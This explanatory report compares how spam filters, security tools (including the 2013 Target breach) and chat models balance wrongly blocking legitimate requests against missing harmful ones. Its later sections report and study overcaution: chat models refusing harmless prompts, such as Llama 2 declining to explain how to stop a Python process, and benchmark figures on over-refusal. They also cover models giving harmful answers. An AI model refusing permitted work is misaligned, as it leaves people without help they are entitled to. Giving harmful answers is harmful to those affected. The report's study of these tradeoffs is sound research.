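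Google has since emphasised the share of spam, phishing and malware it blocks. CircleID's *Gmail Is Blocking 100 Million More Spam Messages Every Day With AI* (2019) reports Google's claim that this share is more than 99.9%, and Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* still gives that figure. This figure cannot be compared directly with the earlier ones. If one message in an inbox of 1,000 is spam, the inbox is 0.1% spam, but the filter's miss rate would be 0.1% if 1,000 spam messages had arrived and 0.01% if 10,000 had.

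Google seems not to have published a false-block rate for Gmail since 2015, so outsiders cannot tell how much legitimate mail the filter now blocks to reach its 99.9% spam-blocking rate. Virus Bulletin's *'Hotmail and Gmail have best spam filter' says Cascade spam test* (2012) criticised another tester for also leaving out the false-block rate.

### Did users get more spam?

Adjusting any one classifier to block fewer real messages lets more spam through. In the personal-mail test by Androutsopoulos and colleagues, the best filter caught 84% of spam when blocking a real message counted the same as letting spam through, and 47% when it counted 999 times as much.

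Over the years, though, both errors fell while the penalty for false blocks rose. In the July 2009 results from Virus Bulletin (2009), the final score was the catch rate minus the false-positive rate, which gave false positives a weight of one. Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam comparative review* (2010) used a weight of three and a pass mark of 96. The weight had risen to five, and the pass mark to 98, by Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam comparative review September 2015* (2015).

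| | Caught, 2009 | False positives, 2009 | Caught, 2026 | False positives, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 98.23% | 2.55% | 99.982% | 0% |
| Fortinet | 99.11% | 2.63% | 99.950% | 0% |

The two tests used different mail, so the exact improvement is uncertain. But Bitdefender missed only 0.018% of the spam in the 2026 test, so being cautious about blocking real messages could have let through no more than that.

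Better methods explain much of the progress. Before he tried statistics, Graham spent about six months writing rules by hand, and found that stricter rules produced more false positives. More recently, Google changed how Gmail's classifier processes words that spammers disguise with look-alike letters or invisible characters. *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the technique, which trains a small model to represent a misspelt word almost the same way as the correct one. Google (2023) reported that the change raised spam detection by 38% and cut false positives by 19.4%. Gmail was already blocking more than 99.9% of spam, so the 38% figure presumably applies to one part of the filter.

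Users also supply data on both errors. They can press "Report spam" when they see spam in their inbox and "Not spam" when they find a real message in the junk folder, and Gmail trains its filter on both. A language model now helps review these reports. 9to5Google's *Gmail's latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024) says the model handles 1,000 times as many a day as before and helps Gmail block 20% more spam. Most misuse of a chatbot produces no such report. An email provider also has a commercial reason to care about missed spam, because its own users receive it.

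This evidence is weaker for rare or targeted attacks. Virus Bulletin does not create messages to imitate spear phishing, which is aimed at a particular person. It tests about half of the products privately and never publishes their results. Vendors also receive weekly feedback outside the official test periods, including examples of messages their product got wrong, so their products may do better on Virus Bulletin's mail than on their customers' mail.

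The false-positive counts are small too. Microsoft, in *Why you need large data sets to measure yourself effectively*, warns that with fewer than 2,500 legitimate messages, one chance mistake can badly distort a filter's result. A filter can also look better than it is by chance. One that wrongly blocks one legitimate message in 1,000 would have about a 31% chance of passing all 1,177 without an error.

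### The senders

Wrongly filtering a message also harms its sender, who is usually not the provider's customer. A shop may lose a sale because its receipt or newsletter went to junk. In 2006 Lyris, an email marketing firm, subscribed to many legitimate newsletters and counted how many failed to reach the inbox. Virus Bulletin's *Gmail slashes spam FPs* (2006) reports that Gmail wrongly filtered 2.97% of them, down from an unusual 44% in the previous quarter, and that Hotmail wrongly filtered 18.2%. Lyris had an interest in the subject, but the newsletters were not spam, since it had signed up for them.

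Spam filters become stricter when their designers ignore the extra work that false blocks create for senders. In the scheme of Androutsopoulos and colleagues, leaving out this work reduces the weight on a false block from nine to one, which lowers the threshold for blocking a message from a 90% probability of spam to 50%. This is the opposite of the usual worry about permissiveness, because here the provider avoids part of the burden of false blocks.

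VBSpam also gives newsletters little weight, on the grounds that it is less clear whether people want them. Each wrongly blocked newsletter counts as a fifth of an ordinary false positive, and the penalty stops growing once a product has blocked a fifth of the newsletters. In the May 2026 test, a product could have blocked all 53 newsletters and lost only 0.9 points. If it made no other mistakes, it would still have passed, but without the higher award.

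Gmail's Postmaster Tools, launched in 2015, help large senders by showing them their delivery errors, spam complaints and reputation with the filter. According to Leave Me Alone, a company that sells software for clearing inboxes, Google also tells bulk senders to keep spam complaints below 0.1% and to avoid reaching 0.3%. Marketing mail must include a one-click unsubscribe option, and senders have 48 hours to act on a request. A business that dislikes these terms cannot avoid them by switching providers, because its customers chose Gmail.

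## Enterprise security tools left in alert-only mode

Many business security tools can run in alert-only mode, in which the tool records a suspicious event and may alert staff but lets the traffic through. This mode never blocks legitimate work, but it stops an attack only if somebody reads the alert and acts in time. A company can therefore have an excellent detector and still get little protection from it.

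### Detection mode and prevention mode

An intrusion detection system inspects a copy of a network's traffic and raises an alert when something looks like an attack. An intrusion prevention system sits in the path of the traffic and can block it. Both can use the same rules. In Snort, a widely used open-source system, the first word of a rule sets whether a match triggers an alert or a block.

A web application firewall checks requests to a website for attacks such as SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a login form or search box. Microsoft's cloud firewall has a detection mode, which logs suspicious requests but lets them pass, and a prevention mode, which blocks them. Microsoft recommends prevention mode.

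Customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, choose for each rule whether to block matching requests or only count them. AWS's *How are the metrics and logs formatted for the count rule action* explains that a rule set to "count" still checks every request and reports matches in the logs.

New rules usually start in count mode for good reason. AWS advises customers to try them in a test environment and then in count mode on real traffic. It recommends at least two weeks of monitoring after the switch to blocking, with an alarm for unexpected rises in blocked requests and a procedure for returning quickly to count mode. The alarm helps catch false blocks but would not detect a rise in missed attacks.

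In a forum post, *Keycloak behind Azure Application Gateway and Web Application Firewall*, a user of Keycloak, a program that manages logins, described trying to switch Microsoft's firewall from detection mode to prevention mode. People could no longer log in reliably through outside identity providers, because their login data seemed to match attack rules at random and the firewall now blocked each match instead of only recording it.

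AWS's *Testing and tuning* describes two ways to fix a rule that blocks a legitimate web address. The customer can set the rule back to count, which relieves the problem "temporarily" but lets in attacks the rule used to stop, or write an exception for that address and keep the rule for everything else. The exception is safer but takes more work. Users don't complain about a rule in count mode, so nobody has a pressing reason to set it to block again.

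Microsoft's *Troubleshoot Web Application Firewall (WAF) for Azure Application Gateway* describes exceptions, and even disabled rules, as normal because the standard rules are strict until someone adjusts them. Customers can limit each change to one site or address.

### A looser default

Those standard rules come from the OWASP Core Rule Set, a free collection that many firewalls use. Its second version produced so many false positives that administrators had to spend time adjusting it, according to netnea, a security company that worked on the replacement. For version 3.0, OWASP removed some rules from the default installation to reduce false positives, and a side project brought stricter rules back as an option called paranoia mode.

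The rule set now has four paranoia levels, and each includes all the rules of the level below. OWASP Core Rule Set's *Working with Paranoia Levels* (2021) describes level 1 as hardly ever raising a false alarm. Level 2 catches more attacks but may flag some legitimate requests, and level 3 adds rules for specialised attacks. Level 4 detects almost every attack but also flags a lot of legitimate traffic. Level 1 is the default, and OWASP Core Rule Set's *What are the Paranoia Levels* recommends it for sites with standard security needs.

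The developers gave up some detection in the default installation to avoid false blocks, as the permissiveness hypothesis predicts. But this did not necessarily make websites less safe, because administrators might have left a stricter firewall in detection mode. Suppose a loose set of rules blocks 70% of attacks, while a strict set detects 95% but only raises alerts. The strict set stops more attacks only if staff respond in time to at least 74% of its correct alerts, which few security teams could do for a busy website.

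Even a firewall in blocking mode may block almost nothing. A firewall using the Core Rule Set adds points to a request for each rule the request breaks, and blocks it when the total reaches a limit. netnea's *Including OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set*, a tutorial, tells new users to keep blocking mode on but set the limit at 10,000. A broken rule adds at most five points, so a request would have to break rules at least 2,000 times to be blocked. The tutorial advises lowering the limit gradually as confidence grows, but if an administrator never does, the firewall will keep letting almost everything through.

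This makes it hard to establish how many companies actually block attacks. A survey of firewall modes would count the netnea installation as blocking. The public figures also come mostly from vendors. Fastly has advertised that about 90% of its firewall customers use full blocking mode, and presents this as evidence that its product causes few false positives. The figure covers only Fastly's customers, who may have chosen it for that reason, so it doesn't describe firewalls in general. There seems to be no independent measurement across a representative group of companies.

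### Why analysts ignore alerts

Alert-only mode depends on people to read the alerts, and Axelsson's calculation, described earlier, shows how easily false alarms can overwhelm those readers. If his detector caught 70% of intrusions instead of all of them, the share of genuine alarms would fall only from two thirds to 58%. But if it caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 1,000, the share would fall to 2%. Reducing false alarms therefore helps the person reading the alerts far more than catching the last few intrusions.

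*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) studied the people who read security alerts. It surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres, the teams that monitor a company's alerts, and interviewed 21. The 99% in the title reflects how practitioners described their workload and is not a measured error rate.

Many of the alarms that the analysts dismissed were technically correct. The tool had detected the behaviour it was looking for, but the behaviour had a legitimate explanation. For instance, a company's own security staff might scan its network for weaknesses, as an attacker would. Alahmadi and colleagues call these alarms "benign triggers". Detecting network scans more accurately would not remove them, because telling an authorised scan from an attack requires information about who is running it and why. An automatic block would have stopped the authorised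 work too.

### The Target breach

In November 2013 attackers used a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor to enter the network of Target, one of the largest American retailers. They installed software on the cash registers to copy card details as customers paid. The breach affected more than 41 million payment card accounts and exposed contact information for more than 60 million customers, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Conn. Leads $18.5M Settlement with Target Corporation over 2013 Data Breach* (2017).

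The best-known reconstruction of the Target breach is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). On November 30 the attackers installed software to send stolen data out of Target's network, and they updated it around midnight between December 2 and 3. Target's malware detection system, made by the security company FireEye, reportedly raised an urgent alert each time. Target's Symantec antivirus software had already flagged the same server around November 28.

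The data began leaving the network on December 2, about two days after the first FireEye alert, and kept leaving for about two weeks. FireEye's system could delete malware automatically, but Target had reportedly turned that function off. The company began investigating only after the Justice Department contacted it on December 12. It found the malware on December 15 and told the public four days later.

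The Senate staff compiled their report from press coverage and outside analyses, so it is not independent confirmation of the story about FireEye. Target confirmed part of the account in testimony and in a statement quoted in *Target knew of data breach Nov. 30, but declined to act*, a Reuters report in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

| Point | Source of the information |
|---|---|
| Security tools detected some of the intruders' activity, and staff evaluated it | Target's testimony |
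| Staff decided that it did not need immediate follow-up | Target's statement to the press |
| FireEye's system raised an alert at each installation | Bloomberg Businessweek |
| Target had turned off automatic deletion | Bloomberg Businessweek, citing two people who audited FireEye's role |
| Staff may have taken an alert for a false positive | A possibility raised by the Senate staff |
| Most FireEye customers turned off automatic deletion because of false positives | Two outside security experts interviewed by Reuters |

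Nobody has publicly established why Target turned off automatic deletion. The two experts, Shane Shook and John Strand, told Reuters that the function was known for mistaking harmless data for malware, which could halt a company's email and web traffic. This could explain Target's decision, but they were describing FireEye's customers in general. Both had worked with the product, and Shook was an executive at another security company. Neither gave survey figures for the claim that the "vast majority" of customers had also turned the function off.

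The amount of data explains why staff might overlook a genuine alert. Target's chief financial officer, John Mulligan, testified at a 2014 Senate Commerce Committee hearing that the company logged more than a billion events a day (*Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches*, 2015). Software reduced these to a few hundred for staff to review, and the staff opened dozens of cases a day for further assessment. If 300 events reached the staff, the software had passed on about one in three million, a much smaller share than the one in 100,000 in Axelsson's example. Staff still had hundreds of alerts to review each day. The FireEye alert also carried only the generic label "malware.binary", from which the analysts could learn little about the threat.

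Automatically deleting the malware could have delayed the transfer of stolen card numbers out of Target's network while the company still had a chance to stop it. Deletion might not have ended the attack, because the attackers had already updated their software twice and could have tried another version, and the programs on the cash registers were separate.

Target bore much, but not all, of the cost of the breach. In its 2016 annual report, Target (2017) put its cumulative expenses at $292 million, or $202 million after insurance paid $90 million. At the hearing, Senator Claire McCaskill cited an estimate of about $200 million in costs to banks and credit unions, which had to replace customers' cards. The two amounts partly overlap, because Target later paid banks and card networks to settle some of their claims. Target's $18.5 million settlement with the states came to about 45 cents per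 affected card account.

At the same hearing, Ellen Richey of Visa explained that card networks can charge a retailer for banks' losses if the retailer broke the industry's security standards. She said the networks recover only part of the cost, so each party still has a reason to reduce the risk. David Wagner, president of the security company Entrust, warned that a company may protect its data too little if it bears only part of the harm from a breach. In the terms used earlier, such a company's share s is below 1.

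That doesn't explain the ignored alerts very well, though. A company that expected to pay only half the cost of a breach this large would still have had ample reason to act on a warning. Target said its staff evaluated the activity and misjudged it, so the number and poor quality of the alerts are a more likely cause than indifference to other people's losses. If the experts were right about why companies turned off automatic deletion, false blocks contributed indirectly, by leading companies to leave the decision to people with hundreds of other alerts to assess.

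### When programmers stop trusting warnings

Tools that search source code for mistakes have the same difficulty. Coverity sold a program that found bugs without running the code. Bessey, Block and colleagues, who worked on the program, reported in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010) that customers began to ignore it when more than about 30% of its warnings were false. Programmers who distrusted the tool also dismissed complicated but genuine bugs as false positives, which lowered their trust further. Coverity aimed to keep the false-positive rate below 20% for its established checks, and it usually put reducing false positives ahead of finding more bugs when it had to choose.

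For years Coverity also left out checks for concurrency errors, which occur when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with one another. The company could find these errors without too much trouble, but it withheld the checks because even correct warnings were difficult to explain to many users. This is clearer evidence of commercial pressure toward permissiveness than the antivirus and spam results, since the people who made the choice gave the reason themselves.

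*Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) describes Google's system for showing programmers automated warnings during code review. Google counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if the programmer sees it and chooses not to act, even if the bug is real. A false warning that leads someone to improve the code does not count as one. Programmers can click "Not useful" on a warning, and Google can turn off a check whose effective false positive rate exceeds 10%.

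Google set a stricter standard for checks that block work than for checks that only warn. Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues explain in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) that a check may stop a program from compiling only if it produces no effective false positives. A check that doesn't meet this standard can still warn programmers during code review, where Google accepts up to one unwanted warning in ten.

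The 10% limit keeps programmers' attention but does not account for missed bugs, so a check could meet it by reporting only the most obvious mistakes. It also counts a correct warning about a serious problem as a false positive if people don't understand the warning. By Google's definition, the alerts that Target's staff saw and set aside would have been effective false positives, and enough of them could have led to the detector being turned off.

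### MITRE adds harmless activity to its tests

For years, the best-known public tests of business security products, the ATT&CK Evaluations, didn't measure false positives. MITRE, an American nonprofit, began the evaluations in 2018. Its staff imitate a known group of attackers and record which steps each product detects. MITRE doesn't rank the products, but vendors routinely advertise their detection rates, which they could raise by making their products flag nearly everything.

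In 2024 MITRE added harmless activity to its test of security products and reported how many alerts each product produced. Nineteen companies took part, and the simulated attacks imitated two ransomware groups and North Korean attacks on Mac computers. Microsoft said its product detected every stage of the attacks without a false positive, and SentinelOne said its product detected every step with 88% fewer alerts than the median product. These are the companies' own summaries, and companies with worse results had little reason to advertise them. But if the best products could detect everything with few alerts, good detection did not require as many alerts as the other products produced.

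Only 11 companies took part in the 2025 round. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks had taken part the year before but stayed out, saying they wanted to focus on developing their products. CrowdStrike took part and reported complete detection and protection with no false positives.

As with the spam tests, a product can get a perfect result by chance. A large company's computers perform millions of actions a day, so a product that wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000 could pass a short test and still produce thousands of false alarms in daily use. The detection tests also run with blocking turned off, so that the attack can run to the end. MITRE tests blocking separately, and a buyer deciding whether a product can safely run in prevention mode needs the false positives from those tests.

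## Refusal training in chat models

Developers can train a chat model to decline certain requests, so that the model does some of the blocking itself. Researchers call it over-refusal when the model declines a request it should have answered. Unlike the separate classifiers that companies often also run, a trained refusal has no threshold that an operator can adjust. The training examples and rewards set the balance between false blocks and misses, so a developer usually has to retrain the model to change it.

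### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text, and at that stage it will continue a harmful request as readily as any other. Developers then train it on example conversations in which harmful requests receive a refusal. Most then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones.

The harmful requests in the training data share similar aims, but also words such as "kill", "shoot" and "blow up". A model that relies on the words will refuse harmless questions that contain them. The best-known example is "How do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a running computer program. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) quotes Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023, declining to explain how to harm "any living being, including a Python process."

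Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, traced part of this problem to the stock apology that opens most refusals in training data. They trained four models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, each on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. The training sets differed only in the form of their refusals. Some used the apology followed by a reason, and others used the reason alone.

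When the refusals it was trained on began with an apology, Llama-3.1-8B failed to answer 61% of the safe questions in XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound alarming. Without the apology, it failed to answer 29%. For Mistral-7B, the figure fell from 51% to 25%. Asked how to blow up a balloon, the Llama model trained with apologies refused, while the one trained without them gave instructions. Even moving the apology to the end of the refusal reduced these failures, and giving reasons that named the requested act worked better than giving vague ones. Kim and Kim argue that a stock phrase teaches the model to react to surface cues, because the same words follow every alarming request regardless of what it asks for.

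Leaving out the apology weakened refusals slightly. On one set of malicious instructions, the share answered rose from 2% to 6% for the Llama model and from zero to 6% for Mistral. On four collections of jailbreak-style prompts, which try to trick a model past its training, the models did about equally well with and without the apology. This is a much better trade-off than Chegini and colleagues got by adjusting their classifier's threshold.

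Adding harmless lookalikes to the training data doesn't fully solve the problem, and Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, offer a mathematical reason. Every training example has a gradient, the direction of change in the model's internal numbers that would increase its error fastest. Training takes a small step the opposite way. Let ḡ be the combined gradient of the harmful examples. For a harmless lookalike, let g_refuse be the gradient if the target answer were a refusal, and g_help the gradient for the correct, helpful answer. After a step of size η on the harmful examples, the log-odds that the model refuses the lookalike instead of helping change by about

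η × (g_refuse − g_help) · ḡ.

The dot product measures how closely two directions agree. If learning to refuse the harmless lookalike would change the model in much the same way as learning to refuse harmful requests, the dot product is positive, and each harmful training example also makes the model more likely to refuse the lookalike. Chen and colleagues measured this in Llama 2. The harmful examples all pushed the model in similar directions, so their effects added up, while the lookalikes pushed it in scattered directions.

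One remedy for over-refusal changes how a model trains on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It removes the part of each such training step that lies along the shared refusal directions, and it trains the model to keep the two kinds of request apart internally. Compared with the next best method, it reduced over-refusal by up to 14% in relative terms and improved safety by up to 1.2%.

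### Llama 2, Claude 2.1 and the backlash

By late 2023, users were complaining publicly about refusals. One thread on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, was titled "Claude 2.1 Refuses to kill a Python process". Researchers began to measure the problem the same year, when Röttger and colleagues released XSTest with 250 hand-written safe prompts, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history.

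The smallest Llama 2 model appears to have refused about 18% of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest. Al Hasan and Biswas report the rate as 9.8%, but their percentages for this test appear to be shares of all 450 prompts, including 200 harmful ones.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built a much larger test, *OR-Bench*. They had one model write harmful requests and rewrite them as harmless ones, then kept the rewrites that at least two of three other models judged safe. Claude 2.1, Anthropic's model from November 2023, refused 73% of the resulting 80,000 prompts. They also selected about 1,000 hard prompts that at least three leading models had refused, and added 600 toxic prompts to catch models that answered everything.

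When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it listed fewer unnecessary refusals among the improvements. Cui and colleagues found that these refusals fell only modestly on their hard prompts with Claude 3, and much more with Claude 3.5, released a few months later.

| Family | Earliest release tested | Next release | Latest release tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.1: 99.8% | 3 Opus: 91.0% | 3.5 Sonnet: 43.8% |
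| Llama (70B) | 2: 96.0% | 3: 37.7% | 3.1: 3.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023: 57.4% | June 2023: 38.4% | January 2024: 12.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 1.0: 9.7% | 1.5: 88.0% | |

These figures overstate both how often models refused and how much they improved. Cui and colleagues chose the hard prompts because leading models had refused them, so those models were bound to do badly and later models had an advantage. They note, though, that Anthropic's own report on Claude 3.5 also showed a large fall in refusals.

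As GPT-3.5 refused fewer safe prompts, it also refused fewer toxic ones. The January 2024 version refused only 62% of the toxic prompts, and Cui and colleagues conclude that OpenAI had fixed over-refusal at the expense of safety. They describe the same tradeoff in Llama 3. Gemini changed in the opposite direction, refusing far more safe prompts and becoming much safer. Another early release, GPT-4, improved the tradeoff itself, refusing about as few safe prompts as the last GPT-3.5 and many more of the toxic ones.

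### Safe completions

In August 2025 OpenAI described a different way to train refusals (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* starts from a weakness in the older approach, which taught a model to judge the request and then either comply or refuse. The researchers gave o3, an OpenAI model trained that way, two questions about igniting fireworks material that asked for the same technical details. It fully answered the neutrally worded question and refused the one that sounded more sinister. Depending on who was asking, the answer was a miss, the refusal was a false block, or possibly both responses were wrong.

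Safe completions judge the answer instead. The model first learns from examples to choose among a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement-learning stage, one scoring model rates how helpful the answer is, h, and another rates how well it complies with OpenAI's safety policy, s. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is

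r = h × s.

Suppose a complete answer to a risky question scores 1 for helpfulness (h) and 0 for safety (s), for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might have h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1, while a general overview might have h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to give the overview. The formula can still reward giving up some safety for more helpfulness, because a minor violation lowers s only partly. An answer with h = 1 and s = 0.7 would earn more than the perfectly safe overview.

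To isolate the effect of the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which used safe completions but differed from o3 in many other ways. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated answers to 2,000 real user prompts about illicit behaviour.

| | Judged safe, refusal training | Judged safe, safe completions | Reviewers' choice as more helpful |
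|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 87% | 90% | Safe completions 53%, refusal training 30% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | 85% | 90% | GPT-5 56%, o3 32% |

The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, some of them harmless, a grading model rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. In the controlled pair, automatic grading showed slightly worse results in one area, malicious requests about illicit acts.

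This is the clearest evidence that a developer can reduce both harmful answers and wrongful refusals, rather than trading one for the other. But a higher helpfulness score doesn't necessarily mean that fewer legitimate requests were blocked. In the controlled experiment, the gain was small on benign requests and largest on malicious ones, where a refusal with an explanation and an alternative scores higher than a bare apology. Much of the improvement therefore came from more helpful refusals of requests that should have been refused anyway.

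OpenAI also changed what it counted as a violation. Its old policy on illicit behaviour required the model to refuse anything that resembled a request for advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new policy restricts answers that would make harm materially easier, but allows a general overview of how car thieves work. Some answers that would have counted as misses under the old policy are now acceptable. The human reviewers' ratings are useful because they didn't depend on either policy.

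*ALTSTEER* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that developers increasingly train models to give reasons and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals.

### Have refusals fallen and misses risen?

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) presents AI Watchman, a system that repeatedly asks models to reproduce the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues. GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic. This fits OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 refuses fewer requests, but many of GPT-4.1's refusals had little to do with safety. In its first run, GPT-4.1 refused 166 pages, citing the length of the text for 103 of them. The test contains no harmful requests, so it cannot show how often a model answers requests it should refuse.

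AI Watchman also recorded increases in refusals. GPT-4.1 began refusing much more text about Israel in August 2025. In early September, GPT-5 started refusing text about medication abortion, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who send abortion pills by mail. The timing doesn't establish a cause, but Dai and colleagues offer it as a lead to investigate.

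*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) measured misses by giving the same 726 hostile prompts to two generations of models. Half of the prompts combined text with an image. Annotators rated how harmful each answer was and marked blunt refusals separately. The table gives shares of all the annotators' ratings.

| Model | Blunt refusal | Any harm | Moderate harm or worse |
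|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 19.2% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.4% | 26.6% | 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 12.9% | 10.7% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.4% | 19.1% | 8.2% |

Blunt refusals almost disappeared from both the GPT and Claude families, and annotators found some harm in more of the answers. In GPT-5 the increase was entirely in mild harm, and more serious harm became less common, as expected if safe completions make failures milder. Claude's serious failures also increased, so its results fit the permissiveness hypothesis better. By contrast, the newer models from Alibaba and Mistral produced less harm than their predecessors. Alibaba's refused more often, while Mistral's refused slightly less often, from an already low rate.

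The groups of annotators who rated the two generations only partly overlapped, and annotators often disagreed about whether an answer from GPT-5 or Claude was harmless or mildly harmful. This weakens the evidence for a rise in mild harm more than the evidence about serious harm. Blunt refusals nearly disappeared, but GPT-5 may still have refused some requests, since a refusal with an explanation might not have counted as blunt.

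Few studies measure both errors across successive releases. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) did so using an established collection of fixed tests and a set of newly generated prompts. The generated harmful requests were based on documented AI incidents, and the harmless ones were based on Wikipedia passages about sensitive subjects.

| Model | False blocks, fixed tests | Misses, fixed tests | False blocks, new prompts | Misses, new prompts |
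|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 32.8% | 0.7% | 32.2% | 0.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 17.7% | 3.1% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.6% | 2.7% | 3.9% | 32.0% |
| GPT-5 | 12.1% | 4.4% | 7.2% | 3.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.4% | 7.8% | 0.3% | 14.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.7% | 2.7% | 2.0% | 20.0% |

Claude became more permissive on both sets. On the new prompts, its safety score fell by about six points and its rate of wrongly refusing harmless requests fell by 29 points, which many people would consider a good trade. GPT-5 refused more harmless requests than GPT-4o on both sets. It missed far fewer harmful requests on the new prompts but slightly more on the fixed tests. The miss rate of Gemma, Google's family of open models, fell on the fixed tests and rose on the new prompts.

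The new prompts measure misses better than the fixed safety score does. That score averages seven tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests with two that check its output for harmful language. Deniz and colleagues found that the two kinds of test measure different things and that the average had almost no relation to performance on new prompts. But they picked new prompts on which models disagreed, so a miss rate of 32% is much higher than it would be in ordinary use.

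The direction can differ by subject too. In August 2025 FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, published a test of whether models would try to persuade people of harmful ideas. Leading models refused almost every direct request for help with a crime, but many would argue that somebody else should commit one. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade people on clearly harmful topics. They also refused 15–20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control, which earlier models had almost never refused. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request on the clearly harmful topics, up from about 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

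The rate also rose and fell sharply between versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from about 90% to 25% when Kowal and colleagues switched the model from low to high reasoning effort. A company steadily loosening its model to please customers would probably produce a smoother trend.

Refusals and misses changed differently across the models in these studies. Claude refused less and missed more harmful requests between versions 3.5 and 4.5, except on persuasion. GPT-5 replaced blunt refusals with other kinds of answer and made fewer serious mistakes than GPT-4o, but it wrongly refused more often on some tests. The newest commercial models in these comparisons date from late 2025.

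### Why two studies disagree about the tradeoff

Cui and colleagues found that models which refused a larger share of toxic prompts also refused a larger share of safe ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Al Hasan and Biswas compared over-refusal with harmful answers in 21 open-weight models, found a correlation of −0.032, and concluded that the two errors are practically independent. A strong tradeoff would have given a figure near −1, because models that over-refused more would have given fewer harmful answers.

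Cui and colleagues measured how often models refused harmless prompts and how often they refused toxic ones. A general reluctance to answer raises both rates, and a model that answered a toxic prompt with harmless advice looked less safe than one that refused. Al Hasan and Biswas instead counted a response to a toxic prompt as a failure only if the response was harmful.

The choice of models also affects the result. The audit included several small models built for particular languages or regions, some with weak safety training. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts and still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the toxic ones. No other model refused more than about 11% of the harmless prompts, so Airavata has a large effect on the correlation. Without it, the correlation in the published figures is about −0.38. A rank correlation, which Cui and colleagues used,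 is about −0.3 even with Airavata included. The audit therefore also shows a weak tradeoff.

The two studies also used different prompts. Cui and colleagues based their correlation on the hard prompts, which were chosen because models refused them and therefore separate cautious models from permissive ones. The audit used the full set of 80,000, most of which modern models answer, and five of its models gave no harmful answers to the toxic prompts. Scores this close together make a correlation hard to detect.

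Other benchmarks confirm how much the choice of prompts affects refusal rates. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran the same models on five over-refusal tests. The average refusal rate ranged from 6.2% on OR-Bench to 40.5% on their own test, which kept only prompts that at least one model had refused. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) compares OR-Bench prompts with others chosen to lie close to a model's boundary between answering and refusing. Every model family refused more often on the second set, with a sharp increase for Llama 2 and a smaller one for DeepSeek-R1.

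Unreliable grading could also have hidden part of the tradeoff, because random errors in measuring over-refusal or harmful answers pull the correlation between the two toward zero. Al Hasan and Biswas had two models judge every answer. The judges' estimates had a correlation of 0.99 for over-refusal but only 0.36 for harmful answers. One judge found that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers 0.11% of the time, and the other found 1.12%.

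The newer results from Deniz and colleagues are closer to OR-Bench's. Among the 14 models in their main tables, the rank correlation between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones is about 0.8 on the new prompts.

Both findings make sense if each model has its own trade-off curve between refusing toxic prompts and answering safe ones. When Cui and colleagues added an instruction to be helpful and safe to four models, all four refused more prompts of both kinds. GPT-3.5 refused about 35 points more of the toxic prompts and about 55 points more of the safe ones, while the increases for Mistral's large model were about 20 and 10 points. One model may also have a better curve than another. In the audit, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.16% of toxic ones, compared with 11.1% and 0.30% for Llama-3-8B. Meta could have reduced Llama's false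 refusals without accepting more harm if it had known how to train a model as well as Alibaba did.

### Commercial pressure or better technique

Anthropic's promotion of Claude 3 is direct evidence that false refusals mattered commercially, but it doesn't show that Anthropic accepted the model answering more harmful requests in order to reduce them. A company without subscribers could also care about the problem. Meta gave Llama away and still cut refusals sharply between versions 2 and 3.1, although it did want developers to adopt its models.

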